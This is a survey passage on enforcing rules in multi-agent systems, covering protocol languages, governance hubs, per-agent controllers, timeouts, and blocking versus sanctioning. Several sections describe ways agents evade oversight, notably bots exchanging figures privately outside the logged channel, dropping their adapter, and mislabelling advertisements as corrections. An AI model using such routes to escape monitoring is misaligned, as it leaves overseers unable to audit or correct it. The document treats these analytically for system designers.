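Singh's example of a request, a quote and a reply carries over easily to the investment chat. Suppose a customer asks a bank what a certificate would pay out:

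```
Customer -> Bank:  request [out ID key, out sum]
Bank -> Customer:  quote   [in ID key, in sum, out payout]
Customer -> Bank:  accept  [in ID key, in sum, in payout, out answer]
Customer -> Bank:  reject  [in ID key, in sum, in payout, out answer]
```

The four lines could stand in any order. The sequence comes from what each side knows about the exchange, here number 17:

| Point in exchange 17 | Customer knows | Bank knows | Who can send what |
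|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | Nothing | Nothing | Customer: `request` |
| The request has arrived | `sum` | `sum` | Bank: `quote` |
| The quote has arrived | `sum`, `payout` | `sum`, `payout` | Customer: `accept` or `reject` |
| The acceptance has arrived | All three values | All three values | Nobody can send anything |

The bank cannot quote first because it doesn't know the sum, and the customer cannot accept before learning the payout. The customer can send only one of `accept` and `reject` in each exchange because both produce `answer`. Once the customer has sent `accept` in exchange 17, `answer` has a value there, and `reject` requires that it have none. The customer can check this in its own record, without asking the bank or a central server. It can still reject the quote in exchange 18.

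A designer who wants a fixed order can still get one by making one message depend on another. To make customers pay first, as in the fast-food restaurant, the designer has the payment message produce a token that the delivery message needs. If the messages don't use a token, payment and delivery can happen in either order.

BSPL handles well two cases that are awkward for automata. The first is when the adviser must wait for figures from three experts. The message that compares the figures has three `in` parameters, so they can arrive in any order, and each further expert adds only one parameter. The second case is the husband's two answers. If the adviser's next message needs both `sum` and `period`, the adviser can't send it after "for 2 years" but can after "yes", provided that something has turned the "yes" into an agreed sum.

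It is also easy to derive each agent's part from the whole protocol. In *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019), Chopra, Christie and Singh point out that an agent needs only its own message history to follow a BSPL protocol correctly. Singh designed BSPL, so they are not neutral, but the point follows from how the language's parameters work.

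BSPL determines which messages an agent can send but doesn't require it to send any. If the customer never replies to the quote, exchange 17 stays incomplete, but no one has broken a rule. BSPL also doesn't restrict the values in messages, so the bank could quote a payout of one real. Singh leaves such matters to a separate layer of meaning, usually made of commitments, which can have deadlines. *Tosca* (2017) connects the layers by taking a BSPL protocol and a commitment and generating a protocol whose messages keep the two parties aligned on that commitment.

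### A checker inside each agent

Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, turn BSPL into a way of programming agents. Each agent has an *adapter*, a general component that reads the protocol and stores every message the agent has sent or received. The developer writes only *decision makers*, functions that choose what to send. A decision proceeds in these steps:

1. The adapter works out which messages the agent can currently send. It presents each one as a form, with the `in` values filled in and the `out` values blank.
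2. A decision maker fills in the forms it wants to send. A buyer's function might complete the form for buying if the price is below 20, and otherwise the form for rejecting.
3. A checker in the adapter tests the completed messages, as a set, against the agent's local history.
4. If the set passes, the adapter records and sends all of it. If it fails, the adapter sends none of it.

The two checks can be written compactly. Let *a* be the agent, *T* the set of messages it proposes, and *K* everything in its history that shares a key with message *m*:

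```
send-check:     for every m in T:
                    sender(m) = a
                    in(m) ⊆ K
                    (out(m) ∪ nil(m)) ∩ K = ∅
                for any m ≠ n in T that share a key:
                    (out(m) ∪ nil(m)) ∩ (in(n) ∪ out(n)) = ∅

receive-check:  receiver(m) = a
                in(m) agrees with K
                out(m) ∩ K = ∅
```

In words, an agent may send a message if the message is its own to send, if the agent has learned every `in` value from earlier messages, and if it does not yet know any `out` or `nil` value. Messages in the same set must not clash either. A decision maker that fills in both `accept` and `reject` for exchange 17 passes the first part of the test, because each message is allowed on its own. It fails the second part because both produce `answer`. The adapter does not pick one of the two, since any choice would be arbitrary. (The published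 definition omits the condition *m* ≠ *n*, but a message would then clash with itself.)

The rule for incoming messages is weaker. Their `in` values must not contradict anything the receiver knows, but the receiver need not know them already. Agents can therefore accept messages out of order, and Christie and colleagues run their agents over UDP, a basic internet service that may lose or reorder messages.

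They prove that agents built this way reach only states that the protocol allows, and that every course the protocol allows could be produced by some set of decision makers. They also prove that the send-check can skip the comparison with the history, because the forms come from the history and nothing changes while a decision maker runs. It only has to check for clashes within the set. If several decision makers run at the same time, the full check is needed.

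To let a seller withdraw a quote, the Kiko paper adds a `Rescind` message that produces `rescinded`, and marks `rescinded` as `nil` in the buyer's `Buy` message. If the withdrawal arrives in time, the form for buying disappears. If the two messages cross, the buyer's history does not contain `rescinded`, so the purchase passes the send-check. The seller's adapter also accepts it, because the receive-check ignores `nil`. Both histories then contain a withdrawal and a purchase, and the protocol doesn't determine which one counts. The same kind of crossing misaligned Alice and Bob, and resolving it takes a rule about commitments. The short listing also lets the seller rescind after receiving the purchase, since `Rescind` has no `nil` parameter to prevent it.

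The receive-check's condition on `out` values is also odd. Suppose the withdrawal arrives before the quote. The buyer learns the price from the withdrawal, so the late quote fails the check because its `out` value is already known. The buyer loses nothing here, since the withdrawal repeated the quote's contents. But if a late message also contained a value found nowhere else, the definition as written would discard that value.

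A larger limitation is that the adapter is part of the agent it checks. It reliably prevents mistakes by a developer who wants to comply, but a rival bank can remove its adapter and send any message. Other agents' adapters catch some violations when they check incoming messages. If a customer without an adapter sends the bank both `accept` and `reject`, the bank's adapter keeps the first to arrive and discards the second. But if the protocol had the customer send `accept` to the bank and `reject` to the adviser, neither could detect the contradiction from its own history. The proofs about Kiko hold for systems in which every agent uses the adapter, whereas Minsky's laws are meant to hold even when an agent's builder does not want to comply.

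### What designers have to give up

Singh's group has since found BSPL unwieldy. A reader of the certificate protocol can tell that two messages exclude each other only by noticing that they share an `out` parameter. In *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2026), the designer states the conflict directly, under the keyword `nono`. Under another keyword, `sayso`, the designer lists who may set each value and whose choice takes priority. For example, if a buyer and a seller both name the item at the same moment, the buyer's choice wins. Software can then check a protocol for unsafe combinations before anyone builds an agent. In one example, the designer forgets to say that accepting and rejecting conflict, so the buyer can accept, wait until the seller has instructed the shipper, and reject just as the shipper delivers. Singh and colleagues also show how to translate a Langshaw protocol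 automatically into BSPL, so agents can still run it without a central server.

In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) tried Langshaw on the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led industry protocol for shopping by AI agents. Modelling the checkout revealed assumptions left unstated in the protocol's documentation, which consists of data formats, prose and examples. One is that a shopping agent waits for each reply before sending the next request. If the agent instead changes an order and immediately completes the purchase, and the second message arrives first, the shop may sell it the wrong thing.

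The Langshaw agent completed checkouts with Google's sample shop. It took 97 lines of code, plus a 163-line proxy to translate its messages. The total of 260 lines is clearly less than the 915 in Google's own sample client, though it appears to leave out the general adapter.

The exercise also revealed a drawback of fixed values. The commerce protocol lets a shopper change an order, but in Langshaw a value never changes, so in the simple version the agent has to cancel the checkout and start another. An observer can't distinguish this from a customer who has changed their mind. A second version numbers the revisions instead and leaves the agents to decide which one counts. Langshaw also has no proper notation for optional fields, so the simple version fills them with empty values. The test covered only two of the protocol's four roles and used a shared server, so it did not test decentralised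 operation, one of the approach's main attractions.

Nearly all this work comes from Singh, Chopra, Christie and their collaborators, who have also published the software (Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*). The proofs are solid evidence that the method does what its definitions require. There is much less evidence about its speed or its use by other developers, and the Kiko paper lists a performance comparison with conventional systems as future work.

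Information protocols are hard to apply to conversations in ordinary language, mainly because every check operates on named values. Chopra, in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, contrasts the "hard guardrails" of formal protocols with the soft ones of language-model agents that coordinate in natural language. A hard guardrail needs something definite to test, so a program would first have to turn the husband's "yes" into an `accept` for a particular exchange and payout. Much of a group chat also doesn't fit naturally into an information protocol. A "thank you" supplies no value that any later message needs, so the protocol does little to determine which of three bots should respond to it.

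The parties must also agree on what the messages commit them to. Suppose both rival banks adopt the certificate protocol, and each quotes a payout of R$38,600. One means it as a promise, C(bank, customer, R$35,000 deposited, R$38,600 paid after two years), and the other means it as an estimate. Their messages are identical and pass every check. Unless the published rules include the commitment, the customer may not learn the difference for two years.

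## How does a governance service check and deliver a message?

Rules have no effect until a program applies them to messages on their way from sender to recipient. Most systems use much the same procedure, but some run it in one central place, some run it beside each agent, and some split it between the two. Where it runs affects how long messages take and whom the participants have to trust.

### One message, step by step

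Suppose the adviser in the investment chat has asked both experts for a simulation, and the savings expert now sends its figure of R$38,000. A governance service handles the message roughly like this:

1. **Interception.** The message goes to the service instead of straight to the other participants.
2. **Identification.** The service establishes that the savings bot sent the message and that this bot has the role of expert.
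3. **State lookup.** It retrieves the stored state of the conversation, in which both experts still owe the adviser an answer.
4. **Evaluation.** It tests the message against the active norms. An obligation calls for this message, and no prohibition applies.
5. **Delivery or refusal.** It sends the message on. If a prohibition had applied, it would have held the message back.
6. **State update.** It marks the savings expert's obligation as fulfilled and leaves the certificate expert's pending.
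7. **Logging.** It records the message and the decision, so that an auditor can later find out why a message did or did not get through.

If the bots write in ordinary language, the service must also recognise the sentence as an answer to the adviser's request, and it can get that wrong.

A bot may lie about its role, so the service has to identify it carefully. M-Law is the program that enforces laws written in XMLaw. According to *Regulando a Interação de Agentes em Sistemas Abertos*, a thesis on M-Law from the Catholic University in Rio de Janeiro, every message must contain the speech act and the name and role of both sender and receiver. The sender fills in these fields, so a bot could write "expert" as its own role. Another field holds an authorisation for the scene, which the agent must request from M-Law's mediator. In law-governed interaction, an agent's role is stored in its control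 state, which the agent cannot change on its own. The initial control state comes from the group's *secretary*, an agent that keeps the law and the list of members and may ask for a password before letting an agent join.

The service must also finish evaluating one message and updating the state before it starts on the next. Otherwise, two nearly simultaneous replies can both pass a rule that allows only one. A single hub can avoid this by handling the chat's messages one at a time.

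Delivery can fail after the service has updated the state. In Minsky and Ungureanu's database example, a client that gives a colleague five units of budget loses them as soon as it sends the message. If the colleague's side of the network is down, the units are lost to both. Their system therefore produces an *exception*, an event at the sender that reports the failed operation, and another rule in the law returns the units to the sender.

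A governance service can delay or report an undesirable message instead of discarding it. Minsky describes a law that protects a busy server by limiting how often each client may write to it. The sample law drops messages that come too soon, but he notes that a better version would hold them and send them as soon as the limit allows. A law can also let an undesirable message through and send a copy to a monitor.

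### A hub that checks everyone

CognIA, the working version of the investment chat, runs on a framework called SABIA. De Bayser and colleagues describe a filter inside each bot that first decides whether an incoming message calls for a reply. If it does, the bot composes one, and the filter then decides whether the bot should send it. The hub can also check the reply before broadcasting it.

Repeating the check inside the bot makes sense because the bot can take seconds to compose a reply, and someone else may have answered in the meantime. The hub's check covers bots whose filter is faulty or missing. In CognIA, the hub and the bots follow the same table of norms, so whoever changes a rule has to change it in both places.

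De Bayser and colleagues timed CognIA in 2017 on an IBM cloud server with 3 GB of memory. A simulated user went through a script of ten utterances, which required 31 replies from the bots. The slowest reply, at 20 seconds, was one of the adviser's conclusions, which have to wait for both experts' figures. When eight simulated users ran the script at once, these conclusions took about 7.3 times as long on average. The timings include parsing the text, classifying it, calculating returns and calling outside services. Testing a handful of conditions probably accounts for very little of the time, but the experiment didn't measure it separately.

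In Ravel, the platform behind the *finch* chat, a connector links the bots to the hub, which passes messages. A separate governance service interprets the rules and returns a yes or no for each utterance, depending on whether the sender can speak in that turn. Because the service is separate, developers can change the interpreter without touching the hub.

However, the separation creates a new kind of failure, because the governance service can go down while the hub keeps running. The hub must then deliver every message or none. Delivering every message would let bots answer out of turn again, which is annoying in a travel chat and possibly worse in one about money. The 2020 paper on Ravel by de Bayser and colleagues measures how accurately the service assigns turns, but not how much time it adds.

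### A mediator that runs the law

M-Law resembles SABIA's hub, but its single *mediator* is a general program that reads a law and applies it. In an example from Paes and colleagues, an agent tries to ask the accountant for a higher salary, which the law prohibits. (The paper calls this agent an employer, presumably meaning an employee.) The agent's communication module sends the request to the mediator, and its arrival produces an event. The part of the mediator that represents the norm receives this event, determines that the prohibition applies and produces a second event marking the message as non-compliant. The mediator therefore doesn't pass the request on.

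The accountant receives no notice of the request, and the sequence doesn't include a notice to the sender either. Unless the law's author adds one, the sender can't tell a refusal from a slow reply, and an agent programmed to repeat unanswered questions would keep sending them.

A single mediator makes rules about the whole conversation easy to enforce because it holds all the facts and uses one clock to determine whether a deadline has passed. Paes and colleagues accept the risk that it may become a bottleneck in very large systems. They built a prototype of part of SELIC, the Brazilian central bank's system for trading government bonds, with one mediator and ten agents representing financial institutions. The real system had 4,900 participants in December 2004. The prototype is evidence that XMLaw can express such rules, but the team reports no timings, so it does not show whether one mediator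 could handle the full system's load.

SELIC also suits a central mediator because its participants already depend on the central bank. Two rival banks in an investment chat have no such institution between them, so they would have to agree on who runs the mediator.

### A controller for each agent

Law-governed interaction divides the checking among *controllers*, one for each agent. Every controller in a group runs the same law. When the adviser writes to the savings expert, the adviser's controller applies the law to the sending of the message and forwards it to the expert's controller. That controller applies the law to the message's arrival and delivers it to the expert. A controller does a similar job to Kiko's adapter, but from outside the agent.

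To confirm that both controllers run the same law, the sender's controller attaches a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text of the law, and the recipient's controller accepts the message only if the code matches its own. In Minsky's later account, the two agents can also operate under different laws, provided that the sender's law permits sending the message and the recipient's law permits receiving it. Two banks could each keep their own rules this way.

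A matching hash doesn't prove that a controller works properly. Minsky and Ungureanu's 2000 paper deals mainly with accidental violations. When those are the only concern, an agent can use a controller on its own machine. If the agent's owner might tamper with the controller, a trusted authority has to run it elsewhere, and the controllers have to sign their messages.

Where the controllers run has a large effect on delay. Minsky and Ungureanu calculate the *relative overhead*, which is the extra time divided by the time of an unregulated message:

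```
overhead = (t(x,Cx) + e + t(Cx,Cy) + e + t(Cy,y) - t(x,y)) / t(x,y)
```

Here *x* and *y* are the agents, *Cx* and *Cy* are their controllers, *t* is the travel time between two points, and *e* is the time for one ruling. They assume 100 milliseconds between distant machines, 0.1 between programs on the same machine, 1 for a controller's ruling and 2 for a central coordinator's decision. The results for distant agents are:

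| Arrangement | Total time | Relative overhead |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 ms | 0 |
| Each controller on its agent's own machine | 102 ms | 0.02 |
| One central coordinator | 202 ms | 1 |
| One remote controller shared by both agents | 202 ms | 1 |
| A separate remote controller for each agent | 302 ms | 2 |

The paper's most impressive figure, 0.02, therefore applies only when nobody expects tampering. Rival banks would need remote controllers, and if each bank had its own, messages between them would take longer than through a central hub. A fifth of a second hardly matters in a chat, but it would matter more to programs that exchange thousands of messages to finish one task.

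These overheads are estimates, but Minsky and Ungureanu also measured their controller. On a 296 MHz Sun workstation running Java 1.2, it took about 3.5 milliseconds to make a ruling, rather than 1. In tests of 3,000 events spread over one to ten clients, it processed between 290 and 390 events per second and was fastest with five clients.

If each ruling takes 3.5 milliseconds, the formula gives only slightly more overhead with local controllers over long distances, a rise from 0.02 to 0.07. On a local network, where a message is assumed to take 5 milliseconds, the overhead rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Today's computers would need far less time for each ruling, so the extra trips across the network would be the main source of overhead.

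The better argument for separate controllers is that they can handle more messages. At 2 milliseconds per message, a central coordinator can handle 500 messages per second for the whole group. If each agent has its own controller and traffic is spread evenly, the group can handle 500 messages per second for each agent. An agent that sends too many messages then mostly slows down itself and the agents it writes to. Its controller can also stop a flood of messages at the sender, whereas a central coordinator cannot keep the flood from reaching it.

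### Governors and scene managers

AMELI, which Esteva and colleagues built to run electronic institutions, combines the two approaches. Each agent has a *governor*, which filters its messages much as a controller does, and each scene has a *scene manager*, which keeps the scene's state.

*A Distributed Architecture for Norm Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Vasconcelos, describes how the governor and the scene manager divide the work. An agent sends its governor an *attempt*, a message that has no effect yet. If the governor can accept the attempt using what it has stored about its own agent, it does so and informs the scene manager. Otherwise it forwards the attempt to the scene manager, which checks it against the state of the whole scene. If the attempt fails there too, the scene manager sends a refusal message back to the agent's side.

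Under this division, the designer must decide where each rule is checked. Suppose a rule allows only one answer, from whichever expert responds first. Two governors could each accept their own expert's answer before learning of the other's. In the published procedure, the scene manager would then record both answers, because it does not recheck what a governor has accepted. The designer would have to have the scene manager enforce this rule instead.

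García-Camino and colleagues add a third component, the *normative manager*, for rules that connect scenes. In their example, clients and suppliers meet in an online marketplace, where they negotiate in one scene, pay in another and carry out the work in a third. Once a client has accepted an offer and paid, the supplier's painters have to paint. The news travels like this:

1. The client sends its governor the message that completes the payment.
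2. The governor accepts it and informs the manager of the payment scene.
3. That scene manager informs the normative manager.
4. The normative manager's rule now applies, and it sends the new obligation to the manager of the work scene.
5. The work scene's manager resolves any conflict with existing norms, such as a ban on painting, and passes the result to each painter's governor.
6. Each governor tells its painter.

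Conflicts go to the scene manager because it records who is in the scene and in which role. A ban on all painters must also apply to painters who join later, and no single governor could ensure that. To limit traffic, a normative manager receives only the changes that its rules refer to, and a designer can divide the rules among several normative managers.

García-Camino and colleagues seem to overstate the limits of Minsky's approach when they argue that it is too local for such cases because its norms can refer only to one agent's own actions. A ruling at the client's controller can forward a notice to the painter, whose controller can impose the obligation when the notice arrives. But the law's author has to program that notice and make sure it reaches every painter, whereas the normative manager and scene manager handle this routinely.

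Paes and colleagues criticize AMELI for the opposite reason. If several mediators enforce rules about a whole conversation, they must constantly exchange messages to keep their records consistent. Scene managers reduce this problem by keeping one authoritative record for each scene, so AMELI is centralized within a scene and distributed between scenes.

The next table compares the designs. The entries on failure follow from how the designs work, not from experiments.

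| Design | What the checker needs | If it fails | Who has to trust it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABIA | The table of norms, the members and their roles | The chat stops | Everyone in the chat trusts the hub's operator | Up to 20 seconds for a complete reply; no figure for checking alone |
| Ravel | Active norms, roles, the last two senders and any mentions | The hub lets through everything or nothing | Everyone trusts the operators of the hub and of the governance service | One extra request per utterance; no published figure |
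| M-Law | Every scene, norm and clock | All governed conversations stop | Everyone trusts the mediator's operator | A detour through the mediator; no published figure |
| Law-governed interaction | The law and one agent's control state | One agent loses its connection | Each agent trusts the other agents' controllers | Two rulings of about 3.5 ms each in 2000, and up to two extra trips |
| AMELI with normative managers | One agent's state, one scene's state, or selected changes | One agent, one scene or the links between scenes stop working | Everyone trusts whoever runs all these components | Six messages before a payment obliges a painter; no published figure |

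Distributing the checks also splits up the log. A hub has the whole conversation in order, but an auditor of law-governed interaction would have to collect records from many controllers, each with its own clock. A law could avoid this by requiring controllers to send a copy of every message to one recorder, which would add traffic.

### Why obligations are harder to enforce

A service can enforce a prohibition simply by withholding a message. But an agent violates an obligation by sending nothing, so the service has no message to check. It has to detect that time has passed, and even then it cannot make the savings bot calculate a return.

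A *timeout* solves the first problem. In law-governed interaction, the timer for an obligation runs at the expert's own controller, so network delays don't count toward the expert's time limit, but the adviser may wait longer than the two minutes the law allows. If the expert's machine is down, an exception can report this at once, so the law can react before the deadline.

Timeouts are hard to set. In CognIA's timing tests, the developers let the simulated user wait up to 30 seconds for a correct reply, and raised the limit to 240 seconds for eight users. At the average slowdown they measured, a conclusion that takes 20 seconds for one user would take nearly two and a half minutes. A two-minute deadline would then count the adviser as silent when it was only slow. A longer deadline avoids this mistake but leaves the couple waiting longer at an empty screen when a bot has crashed.

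Once the time has run out, a system can respond in several ways.

When an agent doesn't answer, another participant can send a default reply. In CognIA, an adviser replies for a silent expert. It writes "I can only chat about investments" if the user asked for a calculation, and "I didn't understand" otherwise. The first reply looks like a mistake, since someone who asks the certificate expert for a calculation is very likely asking about an investment. A default reply keeps the conversation going, but a user who asked for a calculation still doesn't get one.

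In **reassignment**, the service or a mediator gives the turn to someone else. CognIA's adviser does a version of this before any deadline has passed. If a user raises an expert's topic and the experts aren't in the chat, it invites them and repeats the question. In the travel chats of 2020, two trained models predict who should speak next. If neither model's confidence is high enough, the turn goes to the travel bot, which coordinates the others. Reassignment helps only if the new speaker can do the job. For example, the certificate expert can't take over from a silent savings expert because it has no formula for savings accounts.

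**Acting for the agent.** Minsky points out that a law can have the controller send a message even if the agent has sent nothing. The database law recovers unused budget this way, which works because the message needs only the number of units, and the controller has that. A controller could also send a standard refusal on the savings expert's behalf, but not an estimate, because the formula is inside the bot.

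When an agent has not met an obligation, the service can enforce a prohibition that blocks the agent from doing something else until it does. For example, a buyer may not leave the payment scene before paying, and an expert who owes an answer could similarly lose the right to write anything else. This only works on agents that want to do what the service blocks. It has no effect on a crashed bot, and a bank that has decided to ignore a customer may be content to stay silent.

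### Conversations outside the channel

All these designs check only the messages that pass through them. Minsky and Ungureanu state that using law-governed interaction is voluntary, and that enforcement ensures only that messages sent under a law conform to it. An agent has to accept the law only if it wants something it can't get otherwise. In their example, the database accepts only queries sent under the budget law. If it also accepted other queries, clients could ignore their budgets.

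In the investment chat, the two experts could exchange figures privately before answering the adviser. Their answers would break no rule, and the log would contain no record of the exchange.

Conversations outside the service can also make its records wrong. If the husband and wife agree on the sum in person, the adviser keeps waiting for a "yes" that the husband has already given. If an expert sends its figure directly to the adviser, the service records a missed deadline and may sanction the expert even though it did what the norm required.

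An operator that hosts all the bots can restrict their network connections so that they reach each other only through the hub. It can't restrict people, such as the couple talking at their kitchen table, and outside bots are harder to restrict than hosted ones. A rival bank, for example, runs its bot on its own servers, and the bot may need internet access to look up interest rates. In 2000, Minsky and Ungureanu were working on having the operating system intercept ordinary messages and subject them to a law, which would at least cover programs whose developers had never heard of the law.

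The approach from the database example would still work for the banks. A bank could honour only the quotes in the governed chat's log. Its bot could still write to customers elsewhere, but those customers would have good reason to ask for the quote again in the chat.

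## How does message checking relate to research on normative multi-agent systems?

A governance service that withholds forbidden messages makes some of its rules impossible to break. For example, the savings bot cannot interrupt the couple even if it tries, because the service withholds the message. Researchers disagree about whether a rule that cannot be broken is still a norm, and their reasons matter to designers of such services.

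The disagreement belongs to research on *normative multi-agent systems*, in which agents can follow or violate explicit norms. In their introduction to the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2005) describe the field as the intersection of multi-agent systems and the study of normative systems such as law. A message filter addresses only some of the field's problems, which include how to express norms, how agents can reason about them, and how a system can detect violations and respond.

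### Can an unbreakable rule be a norm?

Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen quote a definition from Andrew Jones and José Carmo that requires norms to "allow for the possibility that actual behavior may at times deviate". They use public transport to illustrate the difference between preventing a violation and checking for one. Ticket gates at a metro station make travelling without a ticket impossible, while a railway may let anyone board and send inspectors to check. Under the quoted definition, only the railway has a norm about tickets.

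Logic gives a similar result. In the 1950s, the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation through its violation. In simplified form, *p* is obligatory if its absence necessarily means a violation:

```
O(p) = □(¬p → S)
```

The box means "necessarily", `¬p` means that *p* does not happen, and `S` means that a violation has occurred. Let *p* be the savings bot's silence while the couple confer. If a filter makes it impossible for the bot to speak, the formula is true whatever `S` stands for, because there is no case in which the bot speaks. The bot is then obliged to be silent only in the trivial sense that it cannot do otherwise.

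But many researchers have used the word "norm" more loosely. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" in 1992, which limit agents to some of the actions they could otherwise take, much as traffic rules do. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen report that in 2005 the most common view in multi-agent research treated norms as constraints of this sort. Message filters therefore have precedent in the field, but what happens to a message that breaks a rule matters more than whether the rule is called a norm.

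### Blocking a violation or punishing it

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, describe two ways to stop forbidden bids in an online auction. The software can refuse to transmit the bid, or transmit it and treat it as void. Both are forms of *regimentation*, a term they credit to Jones and Sergot (1993). With *sanctions*, the bid counts, but the bidder then faces a consequence, such as exclusion from later auctions.

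Regimentation is most attractive when harm is hard to undo. If a bot publishes a customer's account number, for example, a fine cannot undo the disclosure. Regimentation also makes a system more predictable. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) represents a multi-agent system as a graph of possible courses of events. Regimentation removes the forbidden paths from this graph, so a designer can prove that the system never reaches certain states. Sanctions leave those paths in place and discourage agents from taking them, so the designer has to estimate how much each agent minds the penalty.

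One argument for sanctions is that nobody can write rules for every situation. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. It adds that regimentation assumes someone can build a barrier against violations. A message filter is such a barrier, but only for rules it can check. It can stop an expert from interrupting but not from giving a false figure that looks like any other. Artikis and colleagues consider the opportunities for effective regimentation "usually very limited", and sanctions have to cover the other cases.

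Carrel, a system for allocating donated organs, used governor agents to prevent hospitals from breaking the rules, much as governors do in AMELI. *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) recasts the system with rules that hospitals can break. One rule forbids hospitals from accepting an organ if they have already been offered a better match. If a hospital breaks this rule, the institution overseeing the system gains the power to revoke the hospital's certificate.

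A designer might want this rule to be breakable because it does not account for whether the better organ is still available, and organs stay usable only for a limited time. If the better organ spoils before the surgeons can use it, a filter applying the rule literally would block the second organ too, and the patient would get neither. With a breakable rule, the hospital can accept the second organ and explain why. But a hospital that cheats has already used the organ by the time it loses its certificate, so the penalty does not help the patient who should have received it.

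The sanction in this design also relies on regimentation. The message that confirms a transplant requires the certificate as an `in` value in BSPL, a notation for information protocols, so a hospital without a certificate can't confirm a transplant. Sanctions and regimentation are easier to combine than one would expect from the dispute about them.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, make a broader case against regimenting digital spaces. It is easier to constrain people online than in the physical world, so operators are tempted to replace norms with constraints wherever they can. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that this can infringe people's rights and make society less safe. Preventing violations also destroys information, because frequent violations can reveal that agents don't know a rule or that the rule is bad.

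The argument about rights applies to the couple more than to the bots. The argument about information applies to both, but a service can partly address it by logging the messages it refuses. The log would show that the savings bot tried to interrupt forty times, but not whether any of the interruptions would have helped. A bot that has learned that its messages will be refused may also stop sending them.

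### One interruption in the investment chat

Suppose the savings expert has estimated R$38,000 and the certificate expert R$38,600. The husband is now proposing the certificate to his wife, so the bots must stay silent. The certificate expert then finds that it used an old interest rate and that the right figure is R$37,700, so it sends a correction.

If a filter blocks the correction, the couple choose the certificate because of a figure that is R$900 too high, although the savings account would pay R$300 more. In a system that uses sanctions instead, they read the correction in time, the service records a violation, and the certificate bank has to explain the interruption.

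Suppose instead that the savings expert interrupts to tell the couple that savings accounts are the sensible choice. A filter would block the message, as the couple would want. With sanctions, they have already read the advertisement, so the penalty is useful only if it deters the next one. If one interruption in ten wins the bank an extra deposit, and a deposit is worth R$500 to the bank, each interruption earns it R$50 on average. The bank would still profit after paying a R$20 fine each time. Detection is at least certain, unlike with traffic offences, because every message passes through the service.

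The designer could add an exception that lets experts interrupt to correct their own figures. The savings bank could then label its advertisement a correction. To prevent this, the filter would have to evaluate each message's content, which is much harder than checking whose turn it is. Holding corrections until the couple finish talking isn't a good solution either, because they may have clicked to invest by then.

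A mixture of blocking and sanctions seems best for this chat. The service can block ordinary interruptions, deliver anything labelled as a correction, and sanction the bank if the label is false. The bank can still mislabel a message, but the service will detect it because the earlier figure is in the log.

### Rules that define what counts as what

A service can enforce a norm about corrections only if it can tell which messages count as corrections. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre distinguish regulative norms, which oblige, permit or forbid behaviour, from constitutive norms, which define categories that other norms can use. They take the distinction from the philosopher John Searle, who wrote constitutive norms in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of paper counts as a five-euro bill.

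In their main example, a society wants to keep people out of fenced fields. It could forbid anyone to enter a fenced field. Or it could have two norms, a constitutive one by which a fenced field counts as property, and a regulative one that forbids trespassing on property. Both designs produce the same violations in the same situations. But if the society later decides that hedges should have the same effect as fences, the second design needs only one more constitutive norm, and every rule about property then applies to fields with hedges. Under the first design, the society has to revise each rule that mentions fences. The drawback of the second design is that it adds a layer of rules.

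Exceptions also work differently. Suppose people should be able to walk across fenced fields beside a river. A society can permit them to enter such property, or decide that a field beside a river does not count as property. Boella and van der Torre point out that these are different decisions. The second would presumably also affect other rules about property, such as those on selling it.

They define the relation formally by treating the normative system as if it were an agent, whose goals are the regulative norms and whose beliefs are the constitutive ones:

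```
counts-as(p, q | C)   iff   the system believes that p ∧ C has q as a consequence
```

Boella and van der Torre use a logic in which statements do not automatically follow from themselves, as they do in most logics. If fenced land counts as property and property counts as an asset, the logic can conclude that fenced land counts as an asset, but not that fenced land counts as fenced land. They reject the second conclusion because it puts a physical object among the legal categories.

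The husband's "yes" in the investment chat needs a constitutive norm. Under such a norm, "yes" could count as agreement on the sum and the period if the wife has just proposed them. A regulative norm could then oblige the adviser to speak once the couple have agreed. If the chat later gains a thumbs-up button, the designer adds a second way of agreeing without changing the adviser's obligation. Without written constitutive norms, knowledge of what counts as agreement ends up in program code or a trained classifier, where someone reading the rules won't find it.

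### A forbidden act that still takes effect

Constitutive norms also determine who can change the state of an institution. A participant has *institutional power* if its act counts as, say, closing a sale, and *permission* if the rules allow it to perform the act. The two often go together, and message filters easily lose the distinction. Jones and Sergot insisted on it, and later work with Artikis and Pitt built it into software.

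Suppose an auction house forbids its auctioneers to close the sale of a painting while a telephone bidder is still deciding. If an auctioneer announces "Sold!" anyway, the highest bidder in the room gets the painting, because the auctioneer has the power to close the sale. But the auctioneer did not have permission, so the house may impose a fine. If an audience member shouts "Sold!", the sale stays open because the audience member has no power to close it.

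| Who announces "Sold!" | Power? | Permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auctioneer, after the telephone bidder has dropped out | Yes | Yes | The sale closes |
| The auctioneer, while the telephone bidder is deciding | Yes | No | The sale closes, and the house may fine the auctioneer |
| A visitor, in a house that tolerates jokes | No | Yes | The sale stays open, and there is no penalty |
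| A visitor, in a house that demands silence | No | No | The sale stays open, and the house may eject the visitor |

In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot quote an older example from the logician David Makinson. The church forbids a priest to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the priest's religion. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid, but the church may punish him.

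In the second row of the table, the auctioneer has the power to close the sale but not permission to do so yet. A filter misrepresents this case if it blocks the early "Sold!", because it then treats the auctioneer like the visitor, who cannot close the sale. It also misrepresents the case if it delivers the message without comment, because it then treats the announcement as permitted. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* finds that computational systems usually make the first mistake, equating a lack of permission with a lack of power.

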